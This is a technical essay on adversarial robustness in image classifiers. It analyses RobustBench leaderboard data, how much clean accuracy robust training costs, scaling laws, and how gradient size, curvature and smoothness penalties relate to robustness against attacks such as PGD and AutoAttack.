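These numbers come from Bunzel's tables. Some of his figure captions contradict them, including one that puts every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy.

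The gap in clean accuracy between a robust network and the best standard network reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the standard network's better design. Matching networks by publication year barely changes this gap, because the best standard CIFAR networks were already available by 2020. Comparing networks with the same or similar architectures gives a fairer estimate of the loss, between 3.5 and 17.5 points. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

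Even these estimates are rough, because only 90 of the 186 networks have an exact match and 94 rely on a proxy. Many of the best CIFAR-10 networks use WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel found no published standard accuracy. He substituted the smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10, in the same family, reaches 96.0%, so the substitute is probably too weak and understates how much accuracy robust networks lose. The substitution also explains why the top network on the ℓ2 track appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

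On CIFAR-100, one proxy is wrong in the other direction, and by much more. The top robust network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The gap would be only 5.6 points against the 80.75% he lists for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. At least one other network has a similar problem. The largest architecture-matched gap on this track is 34.48 points, and no network on the track has a clean accuracy below 53.8%, so the baseline for that gap must be at least 88.3%. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point average avoids the proxies but covers only ten networks, which may not be typical of the other 28.

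Matching the architecture also doesn't control for the training recipe or the data. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used baselines trained with the original recipes, although improved versions exist, and this probably makes the drop in clean accuracy look smaller. About a quarter of the robust networks on the CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used extra training data. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, one would have to train the robust network and its baseline the same way apart from the attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) follows this design, training several standard architectures from scratch with and without attacks, at a range of perturbation budgets, while keeping the optimiser, batch size and weight decay fixed.

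The averages also include many old networks. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 trail the best standard network by 5.85 points in clean accuracy, about half the average gap for the whole track.

### Why the sign of the correlation changes

More robust networks tend to be more accurate, although every track has a negative average gap. On all four tracks, the ten most robust networks have a higher mean clean accuracy than the track as a whole. The difference is 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.8 on ImageNet.

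The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The gap is between robust networks and standard ones, while the second finding compares robust networks with each other. Robust networks differ in two main ways. Some have better training data, larger models or better architectures, which tend to raise both clean and robust accuracy. Some also put more weight on robustness, which raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

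A simple model makes this precise. Let q be the quality of the training setup and β the weight on robustness. If the two vary independently and their effects are roughly linear, then across a group of networks

covariance of clean and robust accuracy ≈ c_q · r_q · var(q) + c_β · r_β · var(β)

Here c_q and r_q are the changes in clean and robust accuracy per unit increase in q, and c_β and r_β are the corresponding changes for β. The first term is positive because q raises both accuracies, and the second is negative because β raises one and lowers the other. The sign of the total depends on how much q and β each vary within the group and how large their effects are.

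Other differences in setup between published networks can affect accuracy far more than the choice of β in TRADES. In Ye and colleagues' TRADES runs, tripling β changed clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy by only about 2.5 points each. A much larger network from 2024, trained with a β of 5 and hundreds of millions of synthetic images, scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack. These scores are 9.5 and 24.2 points higher than those of Ye and colleagues' network with a similar β of 6.

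Selective publication probably strengthens the positive correlation. Researchers have little reason to submit a network with a very high β and poor clean accuracy, so β varies less on a leaderboard than in a controlled experiment. Controlled experiments are better evidence of how much clean accuracy a network loses by becoming more robust when data and computing power are fixed, since a correlation across the leaderboard mostly reflects differences in resources.

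Standard networks are trained without a β to vary. A new architecture or a larger dataset may move the decision boundary closer to the images or further away, and the training objective doesn't determine which. This may be another reason, besides their different methods, that the studies of 2016, 2018 and 2023 disagree.

### How far scale can go

The large network from 2024 came out of a study of how adversarial training scales. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10-style pictures from image generators. They varied the number of pictures from 5 million to 100 million, and also varied their quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

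L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. B and E depend on image quality, so better images lower E and also make the loss approach it faster.

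With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computing power was to increase model size (N) and dataset size (D) at about the same rate. One version of the fit implies that, with 100 times the computing power, the model should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. By this standard, the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.7% under AutoAttack, was too big for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and reached 71.6% under AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 93.1%. Their largest run raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, to 73.7%, and clean accuracy by 0.6 points, to 93.7%.

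The fit also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. Human performance is estimated at about the same level, and matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ floating-point operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs of the time. The largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same. This makes it a weak prediction, but it is still good evidence that scaling up the 2024 methods was a compute-intensive way to gain robustness.

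One reason for a ceiling below 100% is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and judged 727 invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. If people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

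The match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, not the people, and the three people all worked on the study and misread some of the clean versions of these tiny pictures. Still, the finding exposes a problem with the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even though the right answer sometimes changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

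Claims about scale also depend on what counts as an attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, averaged over random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects and standard sets of corrupted or restyled images. None of these is optimized to find the worst change within a small budget, so the result doesn't show that larger networks have higher robust accuracy as RobustBench measures it.

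### The leaderboard in 2026

When Bunzel collected his data in July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench was from 2024. The top entry on each of the four tracks used MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The survival rates here are calculated from clean and robust accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Top network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival rate |
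|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 78.8% |

The first of these has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It is 1.6 points more robust and has almost the same clean accuracy, so the gain came almost entirely from correctly classified images staying correct under attack more often. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the top network mislabels a quarter of the clean images, and the attack makes it mislabel another 30% of all images.

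It is hard to tell why the leaderboard stopped changing, because it would look the same under several explanations. The scaling results suggest that further gains had come to require a lot of resources, but researchers may also have lost interest in these datasets or stopped submitting their networks.

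## How gradient size and curvature limit what an attack can do

To change the label of a correctly classified image, an attack has to raise the loss. How far it can do so within the perturbation budget depends on how steep the loss is at the image and how much steeper it becomes nearby. Simple bounds on what an attack can achieve use both properties. Several groups have penalised them during training, without training the network to classify attacked images. These experiments help show whether smoothness causes robustness.

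### The slope at the image and the error in relying on it

Qin and colleagues start from any allowed change δ, and add and subtract the rise in loss that the input gradient g predicts:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·g + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g]

The bracket is the error of the linear prediction. Its absolute value can't exceed γ(ε, x), the worst such error anywhere in the budget, so

∣L(x + δ) − L(x)∣ ≤ ∣δ·g∣ + γ(ε, x)

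Under an ℓ∞ budget, the first term on the right is at most ε‖g‖₁, the increase that FGSM is designed to produce, so no attack can raise the loss above L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. If that total is below log 2 (about 0.693), the correct class keeps more than half of the probability and the predicted label can't change.

The linear classifier from the earlier example shows why both terms matter. Its image had a score of 0.9, which an attack of 8/255 lowered by 0.96. The loss starts at 0.341, and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.279, to 0.620, which would leave the label unchanged. The loss actually rises by 0.385, to 0.726, and the label changes. The difference of 0.106 between the two rises is γ. It arises because the logistic loss gets steeper as the classifier loses confidence, even though the score is exactly linear. Local gradient alignment is exactly 1 here, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

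In this example the bound is exact. For a deep network it is usually loose, because the steepest direction rarely leads to the point where the linear approximation has its largest error. The bound also isn't guaranteed to hold when γ is only estimated. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of PGD, which can miss the worst point and return too low a value.

A small γ also limits the slope. Qin and colleagues show this for two common losses using a quadratic approximation, but a simpler argument also works. Suppose we move every pixel by ε against the gradient to lower the loss. Cross-entropy can't go below zero, so ε‖g‖₁ can't exceed L(x) + γ. A loss that is low at the image and nearly linear across the whole budget therefore can't be steep. In principle, penalising non-linearity is enough to control both terms.

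### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how far an attacker has to go. They assumed two classes, measured distance in the ℓ2 norm, and replaced the loss near the image with a quadratic:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Let c be the slack, the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label changes. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which they assume isn't negative. A step of length α then raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². The label can't change until this reaches c. Solving for α gives a lower bound on the smallest fooling perturbation r*:

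‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The upper bound comes from perturbing the input only along u, the direction in which the loss curves most. It uses the same formula, with ∣g·u∣ in place of ‖g‖.

If the slack c is 0.5 and the gradient norm ‖g‖ is 1, an attacker has to travel c/‖g‖ = 0.5 when there is no curvature. With the same slack and gradient norm, the lower bound on this distance is (√9 − 1)/8 = 0.25 for a curvature of 8 and (√25 − 1)/24, or about 0.17, for a curvature of 24. The table repeats the calculation for smaller gradients.

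| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0.5 | Gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If the loss has no curvature, halving the gradient doubles the distance an attack must move the image. At a curvature of 24, reducing the gradient at the image to zero increases that distance by only about a fifth, so a small gradient protects an image only if it stays small nearby.

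In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba report an extreme case in a real network. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with ten steps of PGD, and only 0.25% of the pictures kept their correct label. The gradient at those pictures had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.030, compared with 11.78 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Yet AutoAttack made the ordinary network misclassify every picture, including those with almost no gradient.

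The two curvature bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and u for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions would give about 0.02. In the example, with a curvature of 8 and a cosine of 0.43, the bounds are fairly close, placing the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network between 0.25 and 0.30.

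These bounds are still a poor way to certify a network. They hold only as far as the quadratic approximation does. On CIFAR-10, converting the lower bound to the ℓ∞ norm can also divide it by √3,072, or about 55. Many networks also use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The scores of such a network are made of linear pieces, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere, however sharply the slope changes between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the gradient changes over a short but finite step.

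### Is linearity to blame?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a more linear loss makes a network more robust. These claims are mostly compatible if we distinguish the size of the gradient from how much it changes as the input changes.

The original argument was that many tiny weights add up to a large total slope, as in the linear example. The curvature bounds show that, for a fixed slope, the attacker needs a smaller change if the function also bends. So a linear function is fragile if its gradient is large and robust if its gradient is small, but a curved function with a small gradient could be fragile or robust.

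Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can be constant near each training point and still give different outputs at different training points. Such a function is linear near the data, with a gradient of zero, and all of its non-linearity is between the training points. This is very close to a robust network as described in the curvature results, so the goal is largely the same in both accounts.

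Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about ordinary networks. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would be the best possible attack and PGD would add nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255. FGSM cut its accuracy to 38.0%, but 20 steps of PGD cut it to 0.2%, so the loss was far from linear at that distance. After adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, much closer to what a linear loss would give. Goodfellow and colleagues still had a point about the ordinary network. It was about 95% accurate on clean images, so a single step along the gradient was enough to make it misclassify roughly 60% of the images it had classified correctly.

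Adversarial training makes the loss straighter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on 100 random test images, the few large eigenvalues of the Hessian shrank sharply after adversarial fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues trained five wide residual networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Whether they used 4 or 16 steps made almost no difference. But the straighter loss could be a by-product of whatever makes these networks robust. Testing this requires straightening the loss without adversarial training.

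### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with a method called CURE, for curvature regularization. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the gradient over a short step:

penalty = ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here h is the length of the step and z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient. Penalising all the eigenvalues of the Hessian would require averaging over many random directions, which is slow. Penalising curvature along z alone gives most of the same effect, because only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point towards their eigenvectors. CURE fine-tunes an ordinary trained network for 20 epochs. Each update needs two backward passes, whereas adversarial training against a strong attack needs about ten.

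On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, these were the results under PGD-20:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

For the ResNet-18, the survival rate is 45% with CURE and 55% with adversarial training. CURE's gain over ordinary training seems to be real. With 100 steps of PGD, the wide network's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. If the penalty had only hidden the gradient, the gradient-free attack should have done better than PGD.

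The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the adversarial baselines from earlier work. Qin and colleagues later trained networks with both methods on the same architecture. Adversarial training was 8.2 points ahead under a weak attack (56.8% to 48.6%) and 3.4 points ahead under their strongest one (48.8% to 45.4%), so more than half of its apparent lead was due to the weak attack.

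The CURE results are strong evidence that adversarial training works largely by smoothing the loss. They are weaker evidence that the benefit comes from lower curvature in particular, because penalizing changes in the gradient can also shrink the gradient.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Qin and colleagues built their own penalty from both terms of their bound. Their local linearity regularizer, or LLR, minimises

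L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ∣δ·g∣

where δ is the allowed change at which the linear prediction is worst, and λ and μ set the weights. Like adversarial training, LLR has to search inside the budget at every update. But it searches for the place where the loss departs most from a straight line, which may not be where the loss is highest.

LLR's advantage over adversarial training is large when the search is short. With two search steps and no gradient term, LLR produced a CIFAR-10 network with 90.5% clean accuracy and 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. Adversarial training with two steps gave 76.6% and 0%. Adversarial training can produce a jagged loss on which a short search fails, whereas LLR penalises the jaggedness directly. One search step was still too few for LLR, and accuracy under attack was then only 1.6%.

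With a longer search, LLR beat adversarial training under the strongest attack, as described earlier. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, against 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips. The ImageNet test used only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have had to loop over 1,000 classes. It also compared LLR with adversarial training as it was in 2019, which has since improved, as the Swin results below show.

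LLR did badly at a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255 on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 51.2%, about 13 points lower than an adversarially trained network's, and both networks had robust accuracy of about 6%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is unreasonable, because changes of that size visibly add parts of other objects to the image.

They also tested whether penalising γ alone is enough, as the theory implies. Dropping the gradient term lowered robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. Penalising γ therefore provides most of the robustness, but explicitly limiting the slope still helps.

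### Penalising the size of the gradient

The simplest penalty makes the gradient small at each training image without constraining curvature. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1992 to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence on three small datasets of digits and letters. Their networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks but seemed vulnerable to examples made for themselves. This is weak evidence by current standards, because the accuracy tests used one-step attacks and Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty's strength by testing on transferred examples. Later attempts on large datasets were also disappointing.

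Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revived the method in 2024 on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network. They minimised

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

where σ, the standard deviation that they used to normalise the pixels, converts the budget to the network's units. Apart from the weights, this is the loss that FGSM would produce if the loss were linear. It is Qin and colleagues' bound without γ, so nothing in it directly controls the loss away from the image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three budgets.

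| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with about 60% of the computation and no training on attacked images. Doubling the steps of every attack in AutoAttack except the gradient-free one broke only another 0.02% of images, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the result. No one else seems to have replicated the ImageNet result independently. On CIFAR-10, the same team's penalty came within 2.5 points of adversarial training under AutoAttack and was 8 points more accurate on clean images. That comparison unfairly favors the penalty, because the adversarial baseline had a clean accuracy of only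 69.8%, while other ResNet-18s have kept about 82% with similar robustness.

Adversarial training's lead over the penalty grows quickly with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. One would expect this if the penalty doesn't fully limit curvature, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance. However, the adversarial network was trained for a budget of 4/255, which may have hurt its performance at the smaller budgets.

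Measurements at the clean images don't explain the gap. Both robust networks had an average gradient norm of 0.31, and their curvature was nearly the same, at 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The ordinary network's curvature was around a million. On the way to an attacked image, curvature in the network with the penalty jumped just outside the clean image, and its gradient and loss then grew faster than in the adversarially trained network. The average linearity error between random points sampled from the whole attack budget was also more than twice as large with the penalty. The penalty seems to have made the network smooth at the points where it was applied and somewhat less smooth around them.

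### Why the activation function matters

The gradient penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. When trained with the penalty, the ReLU version reached 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the GeLU version reached 60.3% and 30.0%. Under adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6% to 32.6%.

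They attribute the ReLU network's poor result to optimisation. To reduce a penalty on the gradient, training has to differentiate the gradient itself, and in a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so following the derivative doesn't guarantee progress. This fits the network's very low clean accuracy, which shows that it failed to learn the task. The result leaves open whether small gradients can protect ReLU networks, because training never produced a good one to test. It may explain why earlier work found the method disappointing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, even with smooth activations.

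Smoother activations don't always make a network more robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR networks with a family of activations whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. With three kinds of adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this maximum was between 4 and 10. Networks with gentler activations seemed to lack flexibility, and those with sharper ones generalised worse. SiLU has a maximum of 0.5 and GeLU about 0.8, both below this range. The exact range is uncertain because each setting had only one training run. The curvature they linked to worse robustness was that of the loss as the weights change, which gives little direct evidence of how the loss bends as the image changes.

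### Separating curvature from gradient size

CURE, LLR and the gradient penalty all tend to change slope and curvature together. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closest to separating them. They divide the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient, to get a "normalised curvature" that doesn't change when the loss is simply multiplied by a constant. Within a distance r, the gradient can grow by a factor of at most exp(rC), where C is the largest normalised curvature in that region. To a quadratic approximation, the loss can change by at most

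r‖g‖ · (1 + ½rC)

Their networks keep C low by design. Curvature comes from the activations, since linear layers have none, and other layers can then amplify it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore gave each activation an adjustable sharpness, limited how much each layer could stretch its input, and penalised both during training. Constraining either the activations or the normalisation layers was enough by itself, while constraining only the convolutions had no benefit.

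They compared several methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
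| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Training for low curvature alone cut normalised curvature by three-quarters, to nearly the level of adversarial training, but raised robust accuracy by only about two percentage points because the gradient was still large. The resulting network is a real example of the fragile linear function discussed in the dispute over linearity.

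Once the gradient was small, lowering the curvature did help, by 2.3 points at the smaller budget and 4.6 at the larger one. Again the effect of curvature grew with distance, as the bound predicts. CURE, a curvature regulariser, had the same gradient norm as the plain gradient penalty and almost the same robust accuracy, though its normalised curvature was somewhat higher. In this setting, at least, much of CURE's benefit probably came from shrinking the gradient.

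The table doesn't include the opposite case, a network with a small gradient and the ordinary network's curvature. The gradient penalty reduced normalised curvature by two-thirds as well as shrinking the gradient, so we can't tell how much of its 23-point gain at the smaller budget came from the smaller gradient alone.

The perturbation budgets were also small. The adversarially trained baseline used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and only three attack steps, whereas RobustBench uses a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This explains why the baseline lost almost no clean accuracy, and it makes the baseline a weak standard for the other methods. Under a stronger targeted attack, the combination of low curvature and a gradient penalty still scored lower than the baseline, at 52.5% compared with 55.2%. CURE with a gradient penalty scored higher, at 60.8%, but its clean accuracy was about 1.3 points below the baseline's.

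### Newer penalties

Researchers are still looking for ways to enforce smoothness with less computation. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the longest gradient of any single output score, which it estimates without building the full matrix of derivatives. It cites a 2020 theorem by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that formally connects such penalties with adversarial training. The penalty outperformed the alternatives even when training updated it only once every several steps, so it added negligible computation.

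Single-step adversarial training has its own smoothness penalties, including GradAlign and NuAT. GradAlign keeps the gradient's direction steady but does not constrain its size. NuAT penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Teymourian and colleagues cut NuAT's usual penalty weight from 4 to 1 on datasets with more than about ten classes because training otherwise collapsed.

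*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) goes further and never differentiates with respect to the image. At each step, it computes a few directions to which the network is especially sensitive and penalises the network's response along them. For images with 784 pixels, it used seven directions. Removing those seven from an adversarial perturbation eliminated about two-thirds of the perturbation's effect, while removing seven random directions barely reduced it. Training takes less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large budgets.

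## Whether gradient alignment predicts robust accuracy

How much an attack can raise the loss depends on the size of the gradient across the perturbation budget. Local gradient alignment measures only whether the gradient keeps its direction, so there is little reason to expect it to predict robust accuracy by itself. It is a better guide to whether a one-step attack will do about as well as a many-step one.

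### Aligned gradients without robustness

A linear classifier with two classes, whose alignment is always exactly 1, shows that alignment isn't sufficient. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can move its score s by at most ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights, so

robust accuracy = share of images that it labels correctly and for which ∣s∣/‖w‖₁ > ε

For the image in the earlier linear example, ∣s∣/‖w‖₁ is 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5/255. If the classifier labelled a whole test set correctly but every image were this close to the boundary, it would have 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. If every image were twice as far away, its robust accuracy would be 100%, but its alignment would still be 1.

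Whether an attack succeeds depends on how steep the score is relative to how far it must fall to change the prediction, so the size of the gradient isn't enough by itself either. Multiplying w and b by ten makes both the score and its gradient ten times larger, and the same attacks succeed as before.

Deep networks can also be fairly linear and fragile, like the low-curvature network that Srinivas and colleagues trained. Their normalised curvature and cosine similarity both ignore the size of the gradient, so neither can distinguish a fragile linear function from a robust one.

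With three or more classes, even a linear classifier can have an alignment below 1. The gradient of its loss is a mixture of the classes' weight vectors, and the mixture changes as an attack makes one wrong class more likely than another. Some of a network's misalignment therefore comes from the loss function rather than from nonlinearity in the network's scores.

High alignment does suggest that an attack using little compute will work nearly as well as one using much more. Adversarial fine-tuning by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues nearly closed the gap between FGSM, a simple attack, and PGD, a more complex one. They call this somewhat paradoxical because the network became more robust but also, in this sense, "easier to fool".

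### Robustness without aligned gradients

Alignment doesn't seem to be necessary either. Suppose the ℓ1 norm of the gradient never exceeds G within the budget. The total rise in loss is the sum of the slopes along the straight path from the original image to the attacked one, so it can't exceed εG. With ε = 8/255 and G = 10, the loss can rise by at most 0.314. An image that starts with a loss of 0.341 would then stay below log 2 and keep its label, even if its gradient pointed in a completely different direction at every neighbouring point.

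Small gradients also tend to be poorly aligned, as the approximation that Teymourian and colleagues derived for PertAlign implies. Suppose a short step adds a vector of length 0.1 to the gradient, at right angles to it. The cosine between the gradients before and after the step is 0.995 if the original gradient has length 1, but only 0.20 if it has length 0.02. But even after the step, the smaller gradient has a length of about 0.10, roughly a tenth of the larger one's, so an attacker gains much less by following it.

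This argument holds only if the gradient is small throughout the perturbation budget, not just at the image. Low alignment also makes gradient attacks less reliable, because the gradient at each step is a poorer guide to the next move. If a network has low alignment and high measured robust accuracy, it may be robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples within the budget.

### Two networks on Fashion-MNIST

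Durgule may have found a robust network with poorly aligned gradients. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 weights on pictures of clothing. He trained one version against 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2, weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally in both. He then measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, keeping the worst result from three random starts for each image.

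To measure alignment, he recorded single runs of PGD at a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 images that each network classified correctly. The first-step alignment is the cosine between the gradient at the random starting point and the gradient one step later. This isn't quite the same as local gradient alignment at the clean image.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | First-step alignment at 0.1 |
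|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.758 |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.198 |

Alignment was a poor guide to robust accuracy, at least for these two networks. At a budget of 0.1, they had similar robust accuracy but very different alignment, and the slightly more robust network had the lower alignment. Alignment varied a lot between images (standard deviations of 0.208 and 0.300), but with 3,000 images the difference in averages is far too large to be sampling error.

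Durgule also argues that average loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, though his evidence for this is much weaker. He contrasts the small difference between the two networks' average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440) with the 60-point gap in their robust accuracy. But he recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, and the 60-point gap is at 0.2. At 0.1 the gap in robust accuracy is only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses.

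The losses would probably look very different at 0.2, where the first network keeps the right label on only about 10% of the images it classifies correctly when clean. Any misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, so if a single run of PGD did as well as the best of three, the network's average loss would be at least about 0.62.

The same problem affects his preferred measure, the number of steps before the label changes. He reports that it separates the networks clearly, but his plot also uses a budget of 0.1, where the survival rates are about 85% and 89%. Most images never change label in either network, so the measure can't separate the networks by much.

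The alignment result doesn't have this problem, because the alignment and the similar robust accuracies come from the same budget. But it rests on one dataset and one small architecture, and Durgule gives no spread between training runs, although he used three seeds. He also didn't run AutoAttack. This matters most for the network with an alignment of 0.198, because PGD is more likely to miss adversarial examples for that network, and its small lead in robust accuracy might disappear under a stronger attack.

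Durgule suggests that training at a larger budget flattened the loss around each image, so the attack had to search before it found a consistent direction. This explanation fits the argument about small gradients, and the alignment did rise later in the attack. But he doesn't report gradient sizes, so it is untested.

Alignment may still distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones, as it did in *The Scissors Effect*. This is compatible with Durgule's result, because a measure can separate two groups without ranking the networks within either.

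### How far from an image a linear prediction holds

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far from an image a linear approximation works, which a cosine measured at one distance doesn't show. They studied image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary classifier, the encoder Φ is everything before the final linear layer.

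They moved an image x by a distance η in a direction u and compared the change in the embedding with the change that the encoder's matrix of first derivatives, the Jacobian J, predicts. The comparison uses two averages over many directions:

size ratio = average of ‖Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)‖² / average of ‖ηJu‖²

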